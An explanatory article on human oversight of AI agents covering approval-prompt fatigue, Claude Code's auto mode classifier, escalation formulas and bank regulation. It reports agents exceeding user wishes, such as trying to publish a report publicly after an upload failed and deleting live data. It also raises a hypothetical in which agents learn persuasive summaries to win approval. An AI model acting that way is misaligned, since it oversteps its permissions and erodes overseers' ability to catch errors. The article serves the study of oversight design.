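Many people turn off some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, by Anthropic's count, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without asking. Some of these rules allow any command. Far more allow any code in a programming language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly as much freedom, because a Python program can also delete files. 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with all prompts off.

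The security company UpGuard also found, in 18,470 Claude Code settings files collected from GitHub, that developers had given the agent broad rights to download content and to read, write and delete files without asking. The owners of these files had put them online, so they may be less cautious than most developers. UpGuard sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in reporting risks.

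Such settings reduce the protection that prompts give. If a quarter of sessions show no prompts and people refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, they stop about 10% overall, assuming that dangerous commands are equally common in both. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports involving agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to help. Some reports fell into both groups.

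Some users turn off approval prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds per session. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Clicking "always allow" stops the interruptions, but each click permanently expands what the agent can do unchecked. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to constant prompts, an automated reviewer that users may have little control over.

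### Earlier warnings

People ignored warnings long before coding agents existed. Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. They also cite research on habituation, in which people pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it. A warning's appearance also affects how well it works.

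Doctors face a similar problem with clinical software that warns them about matters such as drug interactions. When they see too many warnings, they may stop considering each one, which is known as alert fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues on how workload and repeated alerts contribute to it. A tired doctor can usually dismiss an alert, which means ignoring advice. A tired programmer gets past an AI agent's prompt by approving it, which gives the agent permission to act.

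This history makes the fall in refusals from 17% to 5% easier to believe than a company's experiment alone would. But we can't use it to estimate how large the effect should be for agents, because a programmer can see more permission requests in a few minutes than a phone owner might see in a week.

### Consent without engagement

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that approval is not meaningful oversight if the person hasn't engaged with the decision. Ghosh calls such a person a biological tool for giving consent, according to the Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is correct and safe, and whether it is likely to cause trouble later. She needs to keep track of the agent's plan and what it has already done, but approval requests arrive too fast for that, so she falls back on quick judgements, such as whether the agent's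 explanation sounds fluent.

They also claim that overseeing agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. The evidence for this is weaker. It comes mostly from research on people who use AI to do their work, and the best-known study of lost skill, on colonoscopies in Poland, can't establish that AI caused the decline. The testers failed even at the start of their sessions, so people can be poor overseers before any loss of skill.

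If developers train agents by rewarding them when people click "approve", the agents may also learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, whether or not their actions deserve approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop and don't show that it has happened.

Their proposals include what they call reasoning probes, questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" that the system would ask the user at high-stakes moments before continuing. They also suggest that people record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it can't anchor their judgement. If Ruth had to write why she believed a supplier had changed its bank details, she might notice that her only evidence was the agent's message.

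Asking people to give a reason for every approval would be impractical. If a reason takes 20 seconds to write, 100 prompts a day would take more than half an hour, while three would take one minute. People could also write "looks fine" or ask the agent to supply a reason. Writing a reason helps only if thinking about it exposes the mistake. Most of the programmers who missed silent defects were confident in the code, so they could have written a sincere reason for accepting it.

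Mitchell and colleagues did not test these probes with users of agents. They acknowledge that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, and they recommend combining several measures, including breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI. They reject the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, whereas users must decide whether to authorize an agent's action while a longer plan is already under way. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't rule out people learning to supervise agents better.

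### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Ruth's invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, the people in charge of a high-risk system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret its output and intervene. They must also be able to override, reverse or disregard that output, and stay alert to automation bias.

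The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which gives companies more time to prepare. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

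None of the abilities in that summary is the same as approving every action in advance. An approval prompt lets people intervene, but it doesn't help them interpret a command they don't understand. Mitchell and colleagues criticize governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do with little discussion of whether anyone could realistically do it at each decision.

Remaining alert to automation bias may be the hardest requirement to meet, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions don't prevent the bias. Knowing about the dangers of agents doesn't seem to make people more careful either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers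 adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. For most kinds of action, developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

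## Which stop points make people check

Most of the testers who had to approve every action let a dangerous command through. A firm can instead have an agent stop only at certain actions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, 2025) argue that developers can decide how independently an agent works, regardless of how capable it is. A capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a less capable one can have a lot if it does only simple, well-defined tasks.

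Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and work with the agent and can take over any part. A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent does most of the planning and all of the work. At the two highest levels, the user is an approver or an observer. Ruth's firm could make her a collaborator on payroll and an observer of routine mail, using the same agent for both.

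The framework describes possible designs but doesn't show that any of them is safer. It implies that a firm needn't reduce supervision just because its agent has improved. The firm still has to decide where the agent should stop and what to ask people to do at each stop.

### Questioning the plan

Many agents present a plan before they start. Reading one plan takes less time than approving forty actions, and the user can correct a misunderstanding before it does damage. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, so they don't approve them all by reflex. But a plan can sound sensible and still be wrong, and people may accept it as uncritically as they accept other AI output.

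*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about a plan make people more critical. In the experiment, 214 people did writing tasks with an AI assistant that produced a plan and a draft. Before seeing the draft, one group had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions. Another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Participants then judged whether the draft was ready to use.

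The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, and it didn't make the task more mentally demanding. Asking both questions seemed no better than asking one, and may have been worse. However, participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a firm that relied on its staff's preference might choose the less effective question.

Suppose Ruth's agent plans to match each invoice to an order and pay those that agree. If she has to name an assumption behind the plan, she may realise that it assumes the invoices are unpaid. She could then prevent every double payment in the run with one correction. But reading the plan wouldn't help her catch an amount that the agent later misreads. It is also uncertain how well the result applies to payments, because the participants were reviewing writing, which does no harm until somebody uses it.

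### How far apart to put checkpoints

A checkpoint can reveal mistakes the agent made while carrying out a sound plan. Feng and colleagues describe a consultant who pauses the agent at a particular step, asks for changes to earlier work and has it repeat steps if necessary. They add that the timing affects the kind and quality of feedback people give.

More frequent checkpoints take more of Ruth's time, while less frequent ones let the agent build more work on a mistake. Suppose each review costs *R*, the agent makes a mistake on a share *e* of its steps, and each step it takes after a mistake costs *c* to redo. If Ruth reviews the work every *n* steps, a mistake spoils about *n*/2 steps on average before she sees it:

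cost per step = *R*/*n* + *e* × *c* × *n*/2

This cost is lowest when *n* = √(2*R* / (*e* × *c*)). If a review costs $10, the agent makes one mistake in 1,000 steps and each spoiled step costs $0.50, Ruth should review its work every 200 steps. A more accurate agent justifies fewer checkpoints, but a version that makes a quarter as many mistakes only doubles the best interval, to 400 steps.

The formula holds only if Ruth finds every mistake at the next checkpoint. If she has a 50% chance of finding a mistake at each checkpoint, the average mistake spoils three times as many steps, and the best distance between checkpoints falls from 200 steps to about 115. People who miss more errors need more frequent checkpoints, as long as each one gives them a real chance of finding what they missed before.

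In the coding experiment, programmers found more silent defects just after something visibly broke, so an extra checkpoint at that point could be useful. That result came from only a few cases, though.

### Irreversible steps and forced pauses

An agent should also stop before any irreversible action. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, this rule would stop an agent about eight times in 1,000 actions.

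Ruth's agent would stop much more often, because nearly every invoice ends in a payment. It could instead collect the payments in one draft run and ask her to confirm them together. This would replace 100 confirmations with one, but she may approve the total without reading the list.

A stop can also make people wait before they answer. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested a ten-second wait with people answering school science questions. For each of 30 questions, participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, then gave their final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In one condition, whenever a participant's trust was above 8, the software showed the AI's advice but made them wait before giving a final answer. These pauses reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

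In another condition, participants with low trust waited ten seconds for the AI's advice while a message said that it was thinking. This didn't help. The two delays applied at different levels of trust, so they aren't directly comparable, but people may benefit from a delay only if they have something to think about.

The researchers tested the pauses on one task, with 30 people in each condition. People who face a pause every day might learn to look at their phones until it ends. Pauses also suit rare stops better than frequent ones. A ten-second pause before each action adds 80 seconds to a task with eight actions and nearly three hours to one with 1,000.

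### Answering before seeing the advice

Researchers call interventions such as these pauses "cognitive forcing functions" because they interrupt a quick judgement and make people reason. Medicine and aviation used them first. For example, a hospital might require a doctor to consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Their cognitive forcing functions reduced over-reliance significantly more than just explaining the AI's recommendations did. But people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. The experiment used a simulated AI and came before today's agents, so it can't show how large the effect would be for someone supervising a long task.

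Another way to make people think is to have them answer before they see the AI's advice, so they can compare the two. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend this for agents. But all of Srinivasan and Thomason's participants answered first, and they still followed bad advice. In a second task, doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. When they initially disagreed with the AI and it was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When they initially disagreed and the AI was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

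Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried adapting the AI's behaviour to people's trust. When trust was high, the AI gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. These counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Showing them every time was less effective, and when the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse than if they had never seen any. This suggests people consider counter-explanations more carefully when they see them only occasionally.

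The researchers' best-known figure, a reduction of up to 38% in inappropriate reliance, comes from giving people reasons to believe the AI when their trust was low and they were rejecting good advice, so it doesn't show that a stop point would help people catch 38% more errors.

The method also requires measuring how much people trust the system. Participants reported their trust after every question, which most office workers would find annoying. When the researchers tried to infer trust from how people and the AI had performed, their methods identified moments of high or low trust poorly, scoring at most about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Srinivasan and Thomason also acknowledge that high trust may be justified if the AI is much more accurate than the person.

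The bigger problem with answering first is that the person still has to do the job. If Ruth worked out every payment herself before looking at the agent's version, the agent would save her little work. She could instead do this for five randomly chosen invoices in every hundred, which would keep her in practice and give her some idea of how often the agent is wrong.

### Questions from the agent

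Agents can also stop on their own initiative. Anthropic studied 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. Claude sorted a separate sample of 500,000 completed turns by why the agent had stopped. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
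|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

Only 11% of these stops were requests for approval. Many of the others asked for something the person knew or had to decide, such as "Which building site is this for?", which can't be answered with "yes". If the agent asks whether the bricks arrived in good condition, Ruth can tell it about the phone call that nobody wrote down. If it offers two approaches, she may still answer carelessly by choosing the first one or failing to notice that both are wrong.

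These figures show when the agent asks, but not whether its questions prevent mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as its planning mode may affect how often it asks. The agent also can't ask about a mistake it doesn't suspect. If it is sure that a cost belongs to one building site when it belongs to another, it will record the cost under the wrong site without asking.

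Anthropic argues that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Its evidence is how experienced users supervise Claude Code, but this only shows how they prefer to work, not whether they catch more errors that way. The experiment with the dangerous command supports Anthropic's position better.

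### Warnings about mistakes

A warning takes less time than any of these stops, because people read it once and continue working. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes three experiments in which people classified images of tissue samples by their mix of dark and light cells. A simulated AI advised them and was always wrong about one kind of sample.

In the first experiment, telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time reduced its influence, but telling them the equivalent, that it was right 80% of the time, didn't stop them from following its wrong advice. In the second experiment, people who read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes misclassified 17% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, compared with about 30% for people who read no warning.

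The third experiment repeated the general warning with 243 people. This time it made little difference while people were using the AI. People who had read the warning misclassified 32% of the samples, compared with 35% for those who hadn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance. People who worked without the AI misclassified only 4%, so most participants could probably have got these samples right if they had ignored the AI's advice.

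More than 80% of the people who used the AI in the third experiment said they had noticed it making mistakes. On average, they estimated that about 20% of its advice was wrong, close to the true figure of 17%. But knowing a system's error rate doesn't tell people which answers to doubt, and they still followed much of its wrong advice.

The warning may have helped more once the AI was off. Everyone then classified more samples alone. People who had read the warning misclassified 15% of the difficult kind, while those who had not read it misclassified 24%. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but only the group without the warning did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI.

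### Planted errors

Airports face an extreme version of Ruth's problem, because almost no passenger carries a bomb. Many use threat image projection, which inserts a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain that screeners see a message if they find the fake threat, miss it, or raise an alarm when there is no fake.

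The method makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise seldom get. It also shows their employer how many threats they catch. The idea predates its use in airports. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspection that the psychologist Donald Broadbent mentioned in 1964.

Planted errors are useful only if they resemble real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that some of the fake threats look artificial. If screeners can recognise a fake by its odd edges, finding it is weak evidence that they would notice a real gun.

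The dangerous command in Anthropic's test and the silent defects in the coding experiment were also planted, but only for single experiments, whereas airports plant threats during ordinary work.

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a related routine for submarine crews who review an AI system's reasoning about cyber alerts. The system would handle more alerts itself when the crew was busy, but would still periodically make a person review some. The researchers hope this would keep people from approving everything by reflex. The routine is untested, and it differs from planting errors because nobody knows in advance whether the AI's reasoning about a real alert is right.

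Ruth's boss could plant 20 false invoices among the 500 tasks her agent handles each month. If the agent makes ten errors of its own, she would have 30 to find instead of ten. If she caught eight of the 20 planted ones, her measured catch rate would be 40%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to over 60%. Her boss would also learn only how well she catches the kinds of errors he had thought to plant. The software would have to remove any false invoice she missed before the bank paid it.

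### A few stops or many

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a year and 100 of them are dangerous. If Ruth has to approve every action and refuses 14% of the dangerous ones, about the same share as Anthropic's testers, she stops 14. Suppose instead that the agent asks for her approval only on the 200 actions that look riskiest, which include 80 of the dangerous ones. If she checks these closely enough to catch 60% of the 80, she stops 48, more than three times as many.

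The result depends on two figures:

share of dangerous actions caught = share that reach a stop × share caught there

| Dangerous actions that reach a stop | Ruth catches 60% of them | She catches 30% | She catches 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48% | 24% | 11% |
| 50% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| 20% | 12% | 6% | 3% |

Only four of these nine combinations beat approving every action. If Ruth catches 60% of the dangerous actions at the stops, the stops must include more than 23% of all dangerous actions to beat it. If the stops include 80%, she must catch more than 17.5% of those.

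Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to achieve that. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands. If Ruth did the same at stops that included 80% of the dangerous actions, she would catch just under 14% overall, and her only gain would be time. Yan's participants were also no stricter when they saw fewer prompts. The stops would therefore have to make people check more carefully, perhaps by asking about assumptions or imposing a pause. Experiments on those methods used writing tasks and science questions, so it is uncertain whether the methods could raise the catch rate for dangerous actions to 60%.

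Having fewer stops does give people time to check properly. At ten seconds each, 10,000 approvals would take Ruth almost 28 hours. She could spend two minutes on each of 200 stops and finish in less than seven hours.

The stops might also include less than 80% of the dangerous actions. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its test, so a model can probably pick out most commands that are clearly dangerous. It would have more trouble with a payment to a supplier whose bank details a fraudster had changed the week before, because the payment would look like any other.

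The actions that never reach a stop may also be the most expensive. Suppose the 20 dangerous actions that look harmless would cost $10,000 each, and the other 80 would cost $1,000 each. With 200 stops, Ruth misses all 20 of the expensive ones and 32 of the others, for a loss of $232,000. If every action needs her approval and she catches 14% of both kinds, the expected loss is about $241,000. She catches more than three times as many dangerous actions with the 200 stops, but the firm loses almost as much money. The firm would do better to choose stops partly by how much each action could cost, even if the action looks harmless.

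## When a system should hand a decision to a person

An agent that stops only at some actions needs a rule for choosing which ones. Engineers first worked on this problem for machines that read printed characters. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on such machines. A machine of this kind can guess whether a smudged character is a 1 or a 7, or decline to answer and leave the character to a person. Researchers call this second choice the reject option.

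### Chow's rule

In 1970, Chow worked out how a system should trade errors against refusals. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a right answer 0 and a refusal *c*, the system should answer only when the probability that its best answer is right exceeds 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the system answers if that probability is above 80%. It doesn't have to distinguish 88% from 96%, because it answers in both cases. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general form of the rule, in which the system should refuse whenever the expected loss from answering is at least as large as the penalty for refusing.

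If a wrong payment costs Ruth's firm $100 and asking her costs $2, then *c* is 0.02, and the agent should pay without asking only when it is more than 98% sure. If asking her costs $20, that threshold falls to 80%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also allows the cost of asking to vary from case to case. Ruth can confirm a regular supplier's bill in seconds, but a disputed one may take her half an hour.

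Chow's rule accounts for how good the person is at a particular case only through the penalty for refusing. In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed learning to defer, in which the system also learns how the person tends to decide and hands over the cases where that would help. Suppose the agent is 75% sure of one invoice's tax code and 90% sure which building site another belongs to. Suppose also that Ruth gets such tax codes right only 60% of the time but building sites right 99% of the time, because she talks to the foremen. The agent should ask her about the site and settle the tax code itself, even though it would ask about the tax code first if it went by its confidence alone.

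A system can learn how well a person makes a decision only from records of that person's past decisions, which can go out of date. If the records come from a year when Ruth read every invoice, the system will overrate her once she starts to skim them.

### A rule that includes the reviewer

Ruth usually reviews a payment the agent has proposed, so she may miss the error even when the agent does ask. Without a review, the firm's expected loss is the probability of an error times its cost. With one, the firm pays for the review and still suffers the errors she misses. The agent should therefore escalate when:

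error probability × catch rate × cost of an error > cost of review

Suppose a payment has a 5% chance of being wrong, a wrong payment costs $1,000, and a review by Ruth costs $20. If she catches 60% of errors, a review saves 5% × 60% × $1,000, or $30 on average, so it is worth doing. If her catch rate falls to 20%, a review saves only $10 on average, and the firm loses an average of $10 each time the agent asks her. If she caught every error, the calculation would be the same as Chow's rule.

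For a $1,000 error and a $20 review, the catch rate determines how doubtful a payment must be before it is worth escalating:

| Ruth's catch rate | Escalate if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 60% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 5% |
| 20% | 10% |

According to the formula, if Ruth has been missing errors, the agent should ask her less often unless her manager can get her to check more carefully. A manager who learns about the missed errors may want the agent to ask her more often instead. Raising her catch rate from 20% to 60% would be worth $20 per payment in this example. If her catch rate can't be raised, the firm could keep the agent away from payments that are both risky and hard to check.

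As with routine checking, a more accurate agent justifies fewer reviews, as long as the expensive cases keep reaching Ruth.

The formula leaves out the correct payments she stops. If she stops 2% of correct payments and each delay costs $100 in late fees, the review's benefit falls by about $2. If each delay instead makes a supplier halt deliveries, at a cost of $1,000, the benefit falls by $19, and the $20 review costs more than it saves even with a 60% catch rate.

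### Estimating doubt and attention

Chow assumed the probabilities were fully known. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of them "impossible in practice". *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly wrong. They proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. Ruth's firm could set one threshold for invoices and a stricter one for payroll, where the agent makes more mistakes than its confidence implies.

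Suppose the agent puts the chance of an error at 2% when it is really 5%. It calculates that a review would save $12, less than the review costs, so it doesn't ask, and the firm misses an average gain of $10. Badly calibrated confidence scores can mislead people who see the advice, but here Ruth doesn't see the case.

An accurate estimate of each case's chance of error is valuable because that chance varies widely around the average. Suppose 100 payments have an average error rate of 5%, but 90 of them have a 1% chance of being wrong and the other ten have a 41% chance. If Ruth catches 60% of errors, reviewing all 100 costs $2,000 and saves $3,000, for a net gain of $1,000. Reviewing only the ten doubtful payments costs $200 and saves $2,460, for a net gain of $2,260.

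Selecting doubtful cases may also help Ruth concentrate. About four of those ten payments are wrong, and the visual search experiments suggest that people report more targets when targets are common. The other 90 payments will still contain about one error, which nobody will see. If Ruth reads a few of those at random each month, she can at least find out whether the agent's 1% figure is roughly right.

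Her catch rate also depends on how many other cases are waiting. If the agent sends her 20 payments in a morning, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and she catches 60% of the errors, she will stop 0.6 errors on average. If it sends her 40 and her catch rate drops to 25%, she will stop only 0.5. A system that evaluates each case separately won't account for this, so the firm may need to limit how many cases it escalates, starting with those with the largest expected savings.

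### How auto mode hands back control

Claude Code's auto mode has a cruder escalation rule. Routine actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, go ahead without review by the second model. That model reviews potentially more harmful actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky. The agent then usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without an interface for asking the user, it stops instead, according to Anthropic's March article on the design.

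Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next, so a person was involved in one decision, when something had clearly gone wrong.

Counting blocked actions is simpler than estimating the expected loss from each action, but less precise. Auto mode returns control to the user after three blocked attempts, even at something trivial, but not after it allows a single harmful action. The count is useful mainly as a sign that the agent is stuck or keeps attempting things it shouldn't.

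An escalation system also has to let harmless work through. In March, Anthropic reported that its auto mode had blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It missed 17% of another 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has changed auto mode since then. In a later test with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic warns that this isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

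At Gusto, which uses auto mode by default, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block. If auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with 25 checked actions would include a block even if the agent never tried anything dangerous. Anthropic takes the Gusto figure as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks, but somebody would have to look at what auto mode blocked to know whether the blocks are useful.

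### The comparison in real sessions

Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. It used a model to grade harm from 0 to 10 and counted scores of 7 or more as serious. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that a deletion the user had ordered wouldn't count as unrequested harm.

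The gap between the two modes held at every level of severity Anthropic tested. A comparison by session could even understate auto mode's advantage, because auto mode sessions may run longer, which would give the agent more chances to do harm.

But the two sets of flagged sessions may not be comparable. The percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode, and people chose their own mode. Those who turned auto mode on early may have understood its limits better than those who later got it as the default. All the sessions also came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

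Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, unless users had already chosen another setting. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, so that their administrators could review the change. Anthropic announced on October 22 that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Auto mode may therefore reach office workers like Ruth, who can't read a shell command but might recognise a wrong supplier.

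Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This fits the escalation formula, because a large enough potential loss makes a review worthwhile even when an error is unlikely. If an action has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $100,000 loss and an engineer would catch 60% of such errors, a review saves $60 on average. But the advice leaves users to decide which changes are high-stakes, and someone who has left the agent running for an hour may not be watching when it reaches one.

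### Whether a safeguard makes people take more risks

People may respond to a safeguard by taking more risks, which researchers call risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety features by driving more dangerously, which offset the lives saved. But in 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belt laws reduced traffic deaths overall, and their results didn't support the idea that belts make drivers careless. So a safeguard can do a lot of good even if some people rely on it too much.

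Programmers seem to adjust to safeguards. Most of those Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they were more likely to grant an agent's request in an isolated environment. That is reasonable if the isolation works. Auto mode should have a similar effect, since Anthropic promotes it as a way to leave agents running for hours. Nuro, an Anthropic customer, runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the results in the morning.

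Anthropic also reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). It doesn't say how many of these their colleagues merged, or whether the same people were already producing more before they switched. Keen users of coding agents are probably more likely to try a new mode. The figure is therefore weak evidence that auto mode increases output, and even weaker evidence that it makes users careless.

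Even if auto mode did cause the whole increase, 25% more work would not cancel out a large improvement in safety. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands and the paid testers let through 86.4%. For people like those testers, the agent could attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before auto mode left them worse off. The margin is smaller for people who check well, or if auto mode misses 17%, as it did in the earlier test:

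| Dangerous actions the person would refuse | Break-even if auto mode misses 11% | Break-even if it misses 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 7.9 times as many attempts | 5.1 times |
| 60% | 3.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 80% | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | Worse off already | Worse off already |

The table assumes that dangerous actions do the same average damage as before, but people could also compensate by giving the agent access to more valuable things. If someone like the testers connected it to a live database and the average loss became ten times larger, they would be worse off even if they delegated no extra tasks. Counting pull requests wouldn't reveal this. Anthropic could get a better idea by recording whether people gave Claude Code wider access after August 14, and comparing them with Enterprise customers who had not yet received the new default.

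### What human review costs

Firms have a strong incentive to send fewer decisions to people. Wei You Pan's *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, in The Business Times, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge, made up 20% to 25%. At those shares, halving oversight would cut variable costs by at least 35%, compared with at most 12.5% from halving the price of tokens.

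Pan works for MongoDB, a software company that gains when banks build more agents. He notes that the figures will differ between workflows. Expensive oversight can still be worthwhile. If the bank spends $70,000 on reviews, it should keep them if they prevent $200,000 in losses but change them if they prevent $20,000, unless it needs them for audit or accountability.

Pan recommends that banks decide what to escalate based on the effect on customers, the value at risk, whether anyone can reverse the action and how uncertain the decision is. In the formula, the first three affect how much harm an error does, and the last affects the probability of an error. A large transfer to a new counterparty may need a person, while gathering documents within strict permissions may not. He also wants evidence of where people who intervene catch real problems and where they only cause delay, which would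 help banks estimate the catch rate.

The points at which an agent hands a decision to a person need to be revised when the agent takes on new tasks. When Pan asked an executive at a global bank whether an agent's permissions could adjust immediately to new circumstances, the executive said the question was difficult and needed more analysis.

### Singapore's guidance for banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, takes a similar approach. In its draft *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), MAS proposed that financial institutions assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, then set controls, including human oversight, in proportion to the result. According to Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*, reliance in the draft covers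 the AI's autonomy and the degree of human oversight.

A bank that checks its AI less as the AI improves could therefore see its assessed risk rise, because it relies on the system more. Judging the system only by its accuracy would miss this. Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* adds that the draft told institutions to account for automation bias and decision fatigue when arranging human oversight.

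MAS issued the final guidelines on October 7, 2026. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails, while AI that helps decide on credit or insurance needs stricter controls. The requirements for management oversight and risk assessment take effect in October 2027. Those for controls over the AI itself follow a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

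In July 2026, MAS and eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa, published a more detailed framework for agents called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, software checks who the agent is and which rules apply before each action, then records the decision. The action may go ahead automatically, go ahead with a flag for later review, wait for a person or be refused.

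For example, a bank could allow an agent's $200 payment to a regular supplier, flag an $8,000 payment to the same supplier, hold any payment to a new one and refuse transfers outside the agent's mandate. These fixed rules don't depend on the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty, but they can miss risks that don't depend on the amount. A $200 payment to changed bank details may be riskier than the usual $8,000 payment. Flagging a payment helps only if someone reviews it while the bank can still recover the money.

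SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for agents. For now, banks have to set their own thresholds for escalating decisions to a person.

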